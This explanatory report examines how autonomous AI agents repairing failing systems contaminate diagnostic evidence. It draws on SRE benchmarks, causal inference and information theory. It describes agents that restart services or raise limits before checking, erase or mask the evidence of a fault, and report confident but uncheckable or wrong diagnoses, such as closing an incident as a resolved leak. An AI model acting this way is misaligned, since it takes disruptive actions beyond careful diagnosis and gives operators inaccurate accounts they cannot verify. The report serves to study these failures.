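# How autonomous agents destroy diagnostic evidence by changing a system before testing their hypotheses

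## What a diagnosis needs and what a baseline is

Companies have begun to hand the diagnosis and repair of failing computer systems to AI agents. An *agent* here is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command with little or no human direction. This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the trade of keeping online services running. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 simulated failures for such agents, that developers have already released many commercial and open-source products for this work.

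An agent that can repair a system can also change it before finding out what is wrong. *Evidence contamination* occurs when an agent's own action removes, hides, mixes or creates signals that its diagnosis depends on. Human engineers do this too. Few studies measure how often agents do it, so this report relies partly on measurements of related behaviour and partly on constructed examples such as the one that follows.

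### The checkout incident

An online shop runs a checkout service that stores its orders in a PostgreSQL database. The service keeps a pool of ten open database connections, because reusing a connection is faster than opening a new one. Each customer request borrows a connection, runs its queries and returns it. One afternoon, payments start to time out. An agent reads the service's log and finds the same error on every line: no connection came free within 30 seconds.

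Two explanations fit. One is a connection leak, which Java Advent (2018), a collection of articles for Java programmers, defines as a bug that prevents connections from returning to the pool. Once the pool has reached its maximum size and every connection has leaked, later requests wait for a connection that is never returned. The other is a slow database, where each query takes so long that all ten connections are busy and later requests also have to wait.

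The agent restarts the service and the errors stop. Ten minutes later they have not returned, and the agent closes the incident, reporting that the restart resolved a connection leak.

That report may well be right, but nobody can check it now. A single query just before the restart would have settled the question. *The Cumulative Statistics System*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, describes a view called pg_stat_activity with one row for each server process, including one for each open connection. A connection's row shows whether it is "active" (executing a query), "idle" (waiting for the next command) or "idle in transaction" (in an open transaction but not running a query), and when that state last changed. A leak would have left the ten rows idle or idle in transaction, unchanged for many minutes, whereas a slow database would have left them active.

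"Idle" means different things in a connection pool and at the database. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client metrics*, a shared standard for naming such measurements, sorts the connections in a pool into "idle" and "used". A leaked connection counts as used in the pool while it sits idle at the database. Because a healthy service also has many idle connections at the database, they are evidence of a leak only when the pool counts them as used.

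| Where one looks | Connection leak | Slow database |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, before the restart | All ten used, requests waiting | All ten used, requests waiting |
| Database, before the restart | Ten connections idle for minutes | Ten connections active |
| Pool, ten minutes after | Few used, nobody waiting | The same, if the slow spell has passed |
| Database, ten minutes after | Short queries, short pauses | The same, if the slow spell has passed |

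The restart ended the old service process and closed its connections, so their rows disappeared from the view. The new process started with a fresh pool from which no request had yet borrowed a connection, and it would have started that way under either explanation.

The recovery is some evidence for a leak, because a database that was still slow would have tied up the new pool as well. How strong that evidence is depends on how often a slow database happens to recover in the same ten minutes. Slow spells do end on their own, for instance when a backup finishes, and a restart also lightens the load by discarding the queue of waiting requests. The recovery also doesn't show that the leak, if there was one, is gone. Wooldridge (2017), the author of the Java connection pool HikariCP, told a user that if a pool takes a few days to run out of connections, the leak is probably in code that very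 seldom runs. Ten quiet minutes would be expected with or without such a leak.

How much evidence the restart destroyed depends on what the shop had been recording. OpenTelemetry also recommends a metric for the duration of each database operation. If the checkout service had exported it, the agent could have checked for slow queries after the restart. HikariCP can log a warning when a connection stays out of the pool too long, but Atlassian's *Bamboo HikariCP properties*, a settings guide for one product that uses the pool, lists this warning as off by default. A long enough query would also trigger the warning, so it would not have been enough to identify the cause. In this example, the shop had neither the metric nor the warning.

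### The vocabulary

Most of the experiments on this subject run on Kubernetes, a system that keeps applications running on a cluster of machines. The Kubernetes documentation page *Workloads* defines a pod as a set of one or more running containers, which are packaged copies of a program. A deployment manages a group of interchangeable pods. When an operator restarts a deployment, Kubernetes creates new pods and removes the old ones in stages, a process that the documentation page *Deployments* calls a rollout.

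Pods that are interchangeable for serving customers are not interchangeable for diagnosis. If checkout runs in a pod, only the failing pod holds the ten stuck connections, and Kubernetes is designed to replace such pods smoothly. Agents use this feature often. In Clark and colleagues' logs, restarts of deployments made up 29 to 40% of the changes by two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

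A *read action* is a command meant only to inspect the system, such as opening the log or querying pg_stat_activity. A *write action*, such as a restart, a configuration edit or a code patch, changes the system. Read actions usually affect the system slightly too. For example, PostgreSQL's documentation warns that collecting statistics adds some overhead to queries. Read actions also require permission. An ordinary database user can see that other users' sessions exist, but many of the columns for those sessions are blank, so an agent with the wrong account could run the right query and learn little.

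*Telemetry* is the data a running system emits about itself: logs, metrics, and traces that follow a request from one component to the next. In the incident, it consists of the timeout messages and the pool's counts. The rows of pg_stat_activity, which are not telemetry, show only the current moment and are lost unless somebody copies them.

The *root cause* is the fault that set off the failure. Clark and colleagues use an older scheme from the study of reliable computing, in which a fault produces errors inside the system and the errors become a failure once users can see them. If checkout did leak connections, the fault is the code that doesn't return a connection, the full pool is an error, and the customer's abandoned payment is the failure. An agent that reports "the pool was full" has therefore described an effect of the root cause.

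A *mitigation* restores service, whether or not anyone knows the root cause. The restart was a mitigation. If the leak is real, the faulty code is still there and the pool will fill again.

The *baseline* is the state of the failing system, together with the records of it, before the agent's first change, although engineers often use the word for normal, healthy behaviour. For checkout, it includes the ten borrowed connections, their rows at the database, the contents of the service's memory, the waiting requests and all the telemetry up to that point. The restart destroyed the live part of this baseline but left the stored telemetry alone. A different write action would have destroyed different evidence. If the agent had restarted the database instead, PostgreSQL would have kept its accumulated counters after a clean shutdown but reset them all after a crash or an immediate shutdown. A *snapshot*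 is a saved copy of part of a system's state that people can inspect or restore later. Saving a snapshot of those ten database rows would have taken very little effort.

The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the agent's messages, commands and results during the task. In the incident, it consists of reading the log, restarting, watching for ten minutes and reporting. A reviewer cannot recover the lost rows from it, but can see that the agent never asked for them.

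A *discriminating test* is an observation or change for which rival hypotheses predict different results. Reading pg_stat_activity before the restart was one. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for site reliability engineers, describes diagnosis as repeatedly testing hypotheses and gives two ways to do it. An engineer can compare the system's observed state with what each hypothesis predicts, or can "treat" the system by changing it in a controlled way and observing the result. The chapter's ideal test has mutually exclusive alternatives, so that one result rules some hypotheses in and others out. In its example, which is close to the checkout case, an application cannot reach its database. The network may be down, or the database may be refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal, and pinging the database server may rule out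 a network failure, depending on the firewall.

The agent's restart was arguably a treatment in this sense, but a poor one, because it reset the pool, replaced the process and emptied the queue all at once, and both hypotheses allowed the hoped-for result. The chapter also warns that active tests can change the results of later ones, and after the restart the stuck connections could no longer be inspected.

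A discriminating test also separates only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the checkout code holds its database connection while it waits for a slow payment provider. Those connections, like leaked ones, would be in use in the pool and idle at the database. The times in the rows might help, since a leaked connection stays idle long after its request has ended. But an agent that had not thought of the payment provider could run the right query and still blame a leak.

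### What a diagnosis has to forbid

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic account of why a claim needs a test it could fail. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) calls a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation statement. He calls the statements it rules out the theory's potential falsifiers, and holds that a theory asserts only that these are false and nothing about the statements it permits.

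In the checkout example, a full pool with all ten connections busy running queries would contradict the leak diagnosis. A full pool whose connections have sat idle at the database for minutes would contradict the slow-database diagnosis. Quiet after a restart is consistent with both, so it can't show which is right. A discriminating test resembles, on a small scale, what philosophers call a crucial experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the best-known case, Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight near the sun during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted shifts of different sizes, so at least one theory had to be wrong.

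Popper treats falsifiability as a matter of logic, and he says outright that it does not depend on whether anyone carries out the test. By that standard the agent's report is as falsifiable after the restart as before, because it still rules out the same ten busy connections, even though nobody can look at them any more. A diagnosis of a live system therefore has to meet a practical condition as well as the logical one. It must rule out some observation, and someone must still be able to check for that observation, either in the system or in a record.

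Scientists can usually take this condition for granted. Popper writes that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and asks for a reproducible effect before anyone rejects a theory. An outage is often a single occurrence. Part of the agent's report is still testable after the restart, since an engineer could read the checkout code or run it under load next week to check whether it leaks connections. But those checks could not establish that a leak caused Tuesday's outage. The code might leak only one connection a month, and a database problem might have caused the outage. If the pool fills again, the evidence will return, and the restart will only have delayed the diagnosis and allowed a second outage.

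In *Science*, a lecture on the same theme, Popper (1957) adds that investigators must lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand, by agreeing which observations would mean that the theory is wrong. Before it acted, the checkout agent could have written that ten active connections at the database would rule out a leak. Writing this down would have made it clear that the agent should check the database first. Popper was criticizing psychoanalysis in that passage, and he asked how far the analyst's expectations influence what the patient says. An agent that restarts a service and then cites the service's good health as support for its theory raises much the same question.

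### Wrong, harmful, uncheckable

Reviewers of an agent's work can easily confuse a wrong diagnosis, a harmful action, and an action that makes the diagnosis impossible to check. Any of these can occur without the others.

Suppose the agent had queried the database, saved the ten idle rows, and then blamed the network. The diagnosis would be wrong, but nothing would have been damaged, and an engineer could correct it the next morning by comparing the saved rows with the pool's counts.

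Or suppose the agent had properly established the leak, saved all the evidence, and then restarted every pod at once while forty customers were paying. The diagnosis would be correct and anyone could check it, but the restart would still be harmful because the shop might have charged cards for orders it never stored.

In the incident as first told, the leak may be real and the restart may have hurt nobody. Customers can pay again, but there is no way to find out whether the explanation is true. A manager who looks only at the error graph will consider the restart a success.

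A successful repair is weak evidence for the agent's explanation of the failure. Clark and colleagues score diagnosis and mitigation separately, and they found that agents whose initial diagnosis was wrong still repaired the system in 22 to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers had added unrelated disturbances. In some of these runs, the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis.

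Even separate scores don't measure whether a diagnosis can be checked in practice. The researchers injected the faults themselves, so their grader can compare a diagnosis with the known answer even if the agent has wiped every trace of the fault. The engineers at the shop have no known answer, so they can check the diagnosis only against whatever evidence the agent left behind.

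## How an agent's own action damages the evidence

### Seeing and doing

Whether the restart fixed the checkout service is a causal question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics for such questions. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

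Association is about how likely one thing is when we observe another. A shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and we can calculate how much more likely from sales data. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the chance of y given that we see x. Intervention is about what will happen if we act, for instance if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), the chance of y given that we set X to x. We cannot work it out from old sales data alone, because past price rises may have happened under different conditions. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if we had acted differently. One of Pearl's examples is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?", and the question about the restart has the same form.

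*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave the levels above undetermined. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the commitments of AI agents, turns this into a practical rule that associations are useful for predicting and forming hypotheses but are not enough on their own to authorize an intervention.

The association between an action and an outcome often differs from the action's effect because of *confounding*, where a third factor influences both. Suppose an agent restarts the service in 80 of 100 small outages and in 20 of 100 large ones. Suppose also that restarts have no effect, and that 95% of small outages and 50% of large ones clear up within ten minutes either way. Then 86 of the 100 restarted services recover in that time, against 59 of the 100 that the agent left alone, so someone reading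 the logs would conclude that restarts work.

An analyst who knows the size of each outage can correct for this with Pearl's formula, which averages the recovery rates for each size of outage, weighted by how common that size is. The corrected recovery rate is 72.5% with or without a restart, so the apparent benefit of restarting disappears.

Confounding differs from evidence contamination because it comes from how the agent chose when to act, and it would mislead people even if every trace of every outage survived. But correcting for it requires knowing how large each outage was before the restart. If the agent restarts the system before anyone measures the outage, the analyst can't make the correction.

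### The odds in the checkout incident

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much evidence the agent lost by restarting before it looked. Suppose a leak and a slow database are equally likely at the start, and the agent would find the held connections idle at the database with probability 0.9 under a leak and 0.1 under a slow database. The second figure isn't zero because of cases like the slow payment provider. Suppose also that after a restart, the service recovers for ten minutes with probability 0.95 under a leak and 0.7 under a slow database.

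With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a leak as the first probability divided by the sum of the two. After seeing idle connections, the probability of a leak is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. After seeing a recovery, it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or about 58%.

| Observation | Probability under a leak | Probability under a slow database | Resulting probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
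| Held connections idle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Held connections active | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Recovery after restart | 0.95 | 0.7 | 58% |
| No recovery after restart | 0.05 | 0.3 | 14% |

The agent that closed the incident as a leak was only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss. A failed restart would have been more informative, because it would have made a slow database 86% likely. But nobody wants a restart to fail, and the agent is most likely to stop investigating after a successful one, which provides little information.

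The 58% depends heavily on the 0.7. If a slow database recovered after only 30% of restarts, a recovery would make a leak 76% likely. An engineer who knows the database well might have a good estimate of this rate, but an agent new to the system probably wouldn't.

Some agents might end up far more confident than 58%. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box, so the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model then has to choose without knowing, and it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, even though the correct probability is still one half.

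Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's own action as an intervention, do(), rather than as an observation. The action then leaves the model's belief about the boxes unchanged, and the model learns only from what it finds inside them.

In the checkout incident, the equivalent of the recordings would be old incident reports. Suppose the engineers in them had looked at the database first, and restarted the service in 80% of leaks but only 20% of slow spells. An agent that had learned this pattern, and then restarted the service without looking, could treat its own restart as a sign of a leak. Its estimated probability of a leak would rise from 50% to 80% before the restart had any effect, and to 84% after the service recovered. This extension of the game is hypothetical, and Ortega and colleagues did not test repair agents. They showed that the error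 disappears when the model can see where the prize is before it chooses. For a repair agent, the equivalent is to query the database before restarting the service.

### Would it have recovered anyway?

A manager reviewing the incident may want to know whether the service would have recovered without the restart. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) answers this type of question in three steps. *Abduction* uses the available evidence to update beliefs about the particular case, including factors nobody observed directly. *Action* changes the model just enough to make the supposition true, here by removing the restart. *Prediction* works out what would have happened.

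Abduction is the step that needs evidence from before the action. Pearl illustrates its importance with a fire that starts only if a room has oxygen and somebody strikes a match. An independent coin toss decides each condition, so striking a match in an experiment would start a fire half the time. If a particular room had no fire, it is less likely to have had oxygen, and the chance that a match would have started a fire there falls to one third. If a single coin toss decides both conditions, that chance falls to zero, because a room without a fire must have had no oxygen. Striking a match in an experiment would still start a fire half the time.

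In the checkout incident, abduction means working out how likely each cause was that afternoon. Leaked connections never return to the pool, so a leak would not have cleared up without a restart. Suppose a slow spell had a 0.5 chance of ending on its own within ten minutes, and that the restart raised its chance of recovery to 0.7 by discarding the queue. If all we know is that the service recovered after the restart, the chance that it would have recovered anyway is 0.25 / 0.825, or about 30%.

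Suppose the agent had saved the database rows before the restart. If they showed idle connections, the chance that the service would have recovered without the restart is about 5%. If they showed active connections, the chance is about 62%. The restart and the recovery are the same in both cases, so the manager needs the saved rows to judge whether the restart was probably necessary.

Restarts in a thousand other incidents could improve the estimates of 0.95 and 0.7, but they couldn't replace those rows or show which kind of incident this one was. Pearl makes the same point about medicine, where researchers can't rerun an experiment on the patients who received a drug to see what would have happened without it.

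### How much information an action can destroy

Information theory describes this loss in general terms. Let C be the cause of the failure, S₀ the running state of the service just before the agent acts, and S₁ its state afterwards. The *mutual information* I(C; S₀) measures how much one learns about C, on average, from knowing S₀. It is zero if C and S₀ are independent. With two equally likely causes, it is at most one bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

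Suppose the agent takes a fixed action a, and that C can affect S₁ only through S₀. Then

I(C; S₁ | do(a)) ≤ I(C; S₀).

The state after the action can't contain more information about the cause than the state before it did. This follows from the data processing inequality, which applies to any chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. Mahoney (2014) writes in *Information Theory with Applications* that "the only thing that can happen is you lose information" as you move along such a chain.

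The proof is short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, gets there by counting the information in both states together in two ways. With the action held fixed throughout,

I(C; S₀, S₁) = I(C; S₀) + I(C; S₁ | S₀) = I(C; S₁) + I(C; S₀ | S₁).

The term I(C; S₁ | S₀) is zero because S₁ adds no information about the cause once S₀ is known. The loss from the action is therefore exactly I(C; S₀ | S₁), the information about the cause that the old state would add to the new one. This quantity can't be negative. It is also the information that a saved copy of S₀ preserves, so anyone who keeps a copy loses nothing.

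With the numbers above, checking whether the held connections are idle or active gives about 0.53 bits of information about the cause. The restart empties the pool under either explanation, so checking the new pool gives zero bits at first. Observing whether the service stays healthy for ten minutes after the restart gives about 0.085 bits, roughly a sixth of what the agent could have learned by checking the connections before restarting.

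Those 0.085 bits came through the new pool. If the database is still slow after the restart, it ties up the new pool too, so the cause acts on the service again by a route that doesn't pass through S₀, and the inequality doesn't cover that route. A cause that keeps acting produces fresh evidence, as a leak does when the pool fills again. The damage is much more serious when the cause has stopped. If a database backup slowed everything down for twenty minutes and then finished, waiting after the restart won't bring the evidence back.

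The inequality is also limited because it compares complete states, while an agent sees only part of a state. An intervention can therefore reveal what partial observation missed. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives the example of a computer that can't print to a network printer. The fault could be in the computer or the network, and switching to local printing helps to tell which. If local printing works, that rules out a set of local faults. The troubleshooter then restores the original setting before starting repairs.

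Breese and Heckerman also show why such a test needs a record of the state before the change. Consider a printer icon that should turn grey when the network is down. The icon might work properly, be stuck on grey or on normal, or work backwards. If a technician makes sure the network is connected and the icon then looks normal, it could be working properly or stuck on normal. But if the technician noted that it was grey beforehand, it can't be stuck on normal, so it must be working properly and the network must have been down.

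To make this inference, Breese and Heckerman model the system twice, once before the action and once after, because a repair can make earlier observations out of date. They link the two models by assuming that the icon still responds to the network in the same way. That assumption is reasonable when the action is plugging in a cable, but less safe when an agent restarts a service, since the new process may load different settings or a newer version of the code.

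A repair can also expose a wrong diagnosis. In an example from *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, an agent finds a faulty electrical component and repairs it, but the component still doesn't turn on. The agent can conclude that there must have been a power surge as well, because the example assumes that nothing else happens to the system during the repair. That assumption doesn't hold on a live service, where customers come and go, scheduled jobs start and finish, and other engineers may be making changes.

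The argument therefore supports looking first when the relevant state is easy to read and the action would destroy it, as with the ten database connections. It doesn't justify forbidding agents from ever acting before they have a diagnosis.

### Erasing state

The most direct way to contaminate evidence is to remove it, as the checkout restart did. Deleting a file can do the same. Suppose a server's disk fills up and its database stops accepting orders. An agent deletes the largest log file, which frees enough space for the database to recover. The file might have shown which component was writing so much and when it started. The agent can now report that "excessive logging" caused the outage, but nobody can find out what was being logged or why.

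Erasure can also be harder to notice because new state often replaces the lost evidence. After a restart, for example, an agent can still inspect the connection pool, and it looks healthy. But that pool is only a few minutes old, so a report of "no leaked connections found" doesn't rule out a leak before the restart.

If all the surviving evidence is newer than the failure, the agent may have destroyed the earlier evidence. For example, if the errors began at 14:40 and the process started at 15:10, nothing in that process's memory can show what was wrong at 14:40. Counters close to zero are another clue, as is a log whose first line comes after the first alarm. Routine clean-up also deletes logs, so a reviewer should compare these times with the agent's commands before blaming the agent.

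An agent can erase data without damaging the diagnosis. For example, if it is diagnosing a full disk, deleting the log of a component that could not have filled the disk doesn't make the cause harder to find.

### Masking a symptom

An action can leave the fault and its traces in place while hiding the symptom that would have led someone to them. Suppose the checkout agent had raised the pool's limit from ten connections to fifty. If the code leaks one connection an hour, the timeouts would stop for forty hours. The leaked connections would still be there, and their number would grow every hour, but without timeouts nobody would have a reason to look for them.

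Automatic recovery systems can also damage the evidence, without an agent. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this while building *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of cloud failures for AI agents to diagnose. They injected faults into test applications running on Kubernetes, but Kubernetes sometimes worked around them. For example, marking one machine as unsuitable for new pods could produce no failure, because Kubernetes placed the new pod on another machine.

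They therefore accepted a case only if the fault was active, the expected local failure was present, and any expected symptom higher up had appeared. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults for not producing stable or diagnosable symptoms, though masking may not explain every rejection.

Those checks also suggest how to spot masking after a repair. The outward symptom will have gone, but a measurement closer to the suspected fault will still be abnormal or getting worse. With the enlarged pool, the number of connections in use would keep rising even when there are few customers, which a graph of payment errors alone would not show.

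Masking is usually easier to recover from than erasure because the evidence still exists. But it delays the investigation, and in the meantime routine clean-up or the next deployment may remove the evidence for good.

### Mixing several changes

If an agent restarts the service, raises the pool limit and installs a new database driver before checking the result, a recovery doesn't show which change mattered. Even with two changes, a single recovery can't show whether only one of them worked, both were necessary, either would have been enough, or the service would have recovered without them.

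In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied a system that traded stocks with real money and whose code language-model agents had helped to write and revise. From March to June 2026, the trading account lost 14.8% while an index of Chinese shares rose 5.7%. From July to September, the account gained 15.2% while the index fell 12.5%. This reversal might suggest that something broke in the spring and that somebody fixed it by the summer.

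The records list seven changes between 10 March and 28 June, including new ways of loading and combining predictions, revised model settings and retraining. The dates show when people recorded the changes, not when the changes began to affect trades. The records also don't fully show which version of the system produced each recommendation. Liu and Chen conclude that they can't identify a unique technical cause of the loss or establish that the same model later recovered.

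The market was changing too. Measured against the index alone, the account fell short at an annual rate of about 58% in those four months. When Liu and Chen also allowed for three characteristics of the shares it held, the estimate fell to about 25% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The software may still have been at fault, but much of the loss could have come from the kinds of shares the system held.

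This case shows that mixing can happen over months, through a series of changes that each seemed sensible. A fast agent could cause similar mixing in a few minutes. The case isn't an example of an autonomous agent acting rashly, because people set the agents' tasks and supervised deployment.

A reviewer can spot mixed changes by looking in the trajectory for more than one change between two successive checks of the symptom. In a longer-running system, a good test is to pick one bad output and try to identify exactly which code, settings and data produced it. If nobody can, separating the changes will be very difficult.

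One command can also make several changes at once, as the checkout restart did. Even a perfect list of changes is not enough to establish a cause. Liu and Chen point out that you can know which version ran without knowing whether a different version would have avoided the loss, which is the counterfactual problem again.

### Creating a symptom

An agent can also cause a new failure and then mistake it for part of the original one. Wang and colleagues report an example from the benchmark, where agents had a tool for checking whether a service would accept a connection at a given numbered network port. An agent that tried the wrong port got a genuine connection failure, which it could then treat as a symptom of the production system and use to support a wrong diagnosis.

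The failed connection provides almost no evidence about the fault, because a test at the wrong port would fail whether the service was healthy or broken. In terms of the earlier calculation, the probability of a failed connection is close to 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds should not change.

The agent made this mistake without changing anything; the misleading symptom came from a read action. Cloud-OpsBench replays saved responses from real failures, so agents can inspect the system but can't alter it. Wang and colleagues chose these investigations to illustrate different kinds of error, so the example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

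Another case from the same benchmark shows why this mistake is easy to make. An application was failing because it was configured to contact its database at port 34001, while the database service was at port 3306. An agent tested port 34001, failed to connect, and correctly concluded that the port was wrong. Here the failed connection was a production fault, because the application itself was using that port. The test result would look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the agent has to check which port the application uses and which one the service exposes. In this case it never checked which port the service exposed, so its correct answer lacked a piece of supporting evidence.

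Write actions can also create symptoms. A restarted service often has to rebuild its cache, a store of recently used data, so its first requests may be slow. An agent might take this as proof that the database was slow all along. An agent that tries several wrong passwords may later search the database log, find its own failed logins, and blame the outage on bad credentials.

A symptom the agent caused first appears after one of its own commands, and often comes from the agent's account or address. Timing alone isn't conclusive, because a new symptom may also come from the original fault spreading. It helps to check whether customers' requests fail in the same way or only the agent's do.

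### When measurement disturbs the system

In the wrong-port case, the agent misread a measurement that had left the service unchanged. Sometimes the measurement itself changes how the system behaves, which engineers call the *probe effect*. A classic example is a program that freezes because two of its parts are each waiting for the other. When a programmer attaches a debugger to find out why, the debugger slows one part slightly, so the two no longer block each other and the program runs normally. The freeze returns when the programmer removes the debugger.

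The probe effect can hide a symptom, as it does here, or create one, for example when detailed logging slows a service that was already close to its limit. An agent may be more likely than a person to cause this effect, because it can issue dozens of heavy queries in a minute.

An agent can detect whether a measurement is disturbing the system by comparing the system's behavior with the measurement switched on and off, or by using two methods that disturb it differently. In the checkout incident the risk was small, because the agent needed only one query that returned ten rows.

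## What tests on live systems show about acting too early

To find out whether agents often destroy evidence, researchers need experiments in which agents can change a failing system. Most benchmarks don't allow this because they give the agent recorded telemetry, but two recent ones run on live systems.

### Agents look many times before they act

SREGym, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, runs on live Kubernetes clusters. For each of its 90 problems, the benchmark starts an application, sends it simulated customer traffic and injects a fault, such as a wrong network port, a bad password or a failing disk. The agent can read logs, metrics and traces, and run commands that change the cluster. It submits a written diagnosis, then a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis against the known fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and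 the application is healthy.

The researchers tested Stratus, an agent designed for SRE, with two models, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with one model each. Every combination attempted each problem three times in a quiet cluster and three times with "noise" (short, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers). The agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1 to 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4 to 78.5%. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones would probably do better.

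The agents ran an average of about 19 to 28 read commands before their first write, so restarting things straight away doesn't seem to be the main reason they fail.

That count treats some steps of the investigation as "first writes", because Clark and colleagues classify starting a temporary container as a write, and Codex often did this just to test the network. An average can also hide hasty runs, since one run with 38 reads and another with two would have a mean of 20. The researchers don't report whether runs with more reads ended in better diagnoses.

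The number of reads also doesn't show whether an agent ran the command that would separate its hypotheses. Two commands, one that shows the current state of Kubernetes objects and one that prints logs, made up about 87% of the reads. In one problem, a faulty disk returned intermittent errors, and the databases on that machine crashed. In nine runs without noise, no agent suggested checking the disk. They blamed dropped connections, heavy workloads or the way the application handled errors.

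### Stopping at the first plausible fault

Clark and colleagues call the recurring failure a "greedy" approach. The agent finds something that looks wrong, assumes it is the cause and stops coming up with other explanations.

In one problem, the frontend of an online shop is missing an environment variable, a setting it needs to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any of their runs. Stratus blamed another component with a low memory limit and raised the limit, which left the variable missing. Claude Code blamed the system that collects request traces.

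This did little damage to the evidence. The variable was still missing afterwards, so anyone who looked at the frontend could have found the fault. The agent had wasted time and changed a component that wasn't causing the failure.

A problem involving Valkey, an in-memory database, is more worrying because the agents had the evidence they needed. The fault is an invalid password set on the running database. A service that depends on the database can't log in, so it crashes. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the containers had low memory limits. But they had seen a basic network connection to the database succeed while the application's connection failed, which a bad password would explain better than a shortage of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

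This could turn into evidence contamination, although Clark and colleagues don't report that it did. Valkey normally forgets a password set in this way when it restarts, unless somebody has saved it to the configuration file. If an agent raised the memory limit on the database itself, Kubernetes would replace the database's pod, and the bad password would disappear with the old process. The service would probably recover, and the agent would then cite the recovery as support for its memory theory, having erased the password that would have refuted it.

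Every agent diagnosed faults less accurately when the researchers injected noise (two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes). The rate of correct diagnoses fell by 10 to 11 percentage points for three of the four combinations of agent and model, and by about two points for the weakest. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. The agents caused none of this noise, so the experiment didn't test whether symptoms they had created themselves would mislead them in the same way.

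SREGym also includes *metastable failures*, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into an overload that continues after the trigger is gone. In one example, the application gives up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retries them up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power sets off a storm of retries. These problems pair a visible fault in the application with a tight resource limit that produces no errors of its own. No agent identified both parts. Some still restored the system by fixing the visible fault and restarting the affected services, which cleared the extra traffic. These repairs masked the resource limit, which was still in the configuration.

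### How much a repair supports the diagnosis

The separate scores that Clark and colleagues give for diagnosis and repair show how much a recovery should increase our confidence in a diagnosis. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, without noise, diagnosed the fault correctly in 61.5% of runs. It repaired the system in 89.2% of those runs. When the diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired the system in 61.5% of runs (the matching figures are a coincidence). The overall repair rate is therefore

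0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.549 + 0.237 = 0.785.

About 30% of the repaired runs (0.237 of 0.785) had started with a wrong diagnosis.

Put another way, learning that the system recovered raises the probability that the diagnosis was right from 61.5% to only about 70%. Learning that the repair failed lowers it to about 31%. As in the checkout incident, the failure is more informative than the success. The same calculation for the other agents, again without noise, gives somewhat different results:

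| Agent and model | Diagnosis right | Repaired when right | Repaired when wrong | Share of repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% |

With noise, the last column rises to between 26 and 36%.

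These figures probably overstate how often an agent fixed a fault that it still misunderstood. Some agents revised their diagnosis while repairing the system, and Stratus could undo a failed change and try again. The grading may also reject a diagnosis that names the right component but gets the details wrong, because roughly seven of the nine answers must be "yes". A second diagnosis after the repair, which the benchmark does not collect, would show how many agents had understood the fault by then.

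For someone who reads only the original diagnosis and sees that the service recovered, though, the 30% is the relevant number.

### Comparing an agent with doing nothing

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares intervening with leaving the system alone, a comparison that Clark and colleagues don't report. It puts an agent in charge of a live application for about 90 minutes, during which about sixty faults arrive. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes unless the agent fixes it first. On average, about six are active at once, with peaks of ten or eleven. The benchmark wakes the agent every two minutes and gives it the full history of alerts.

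A random seed fixes the schedule of faults, so the researchers can run the same schedule again with no agent acting. They then compare how badly users fared in the two runs. Let e(t) be the fraction of requests failing at time t, ℓ(t) the fraction taking longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) the number of requests per second. The total degradation is

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt,

which is roughly the number of requests that failed or were too slow. Dividing D for the agent's run by D for the no-action run gives the *degradation level*. If 300 requests suffered with the agent and 240 without it, the level is 125%, and the agent left users worse off than doing nothing.

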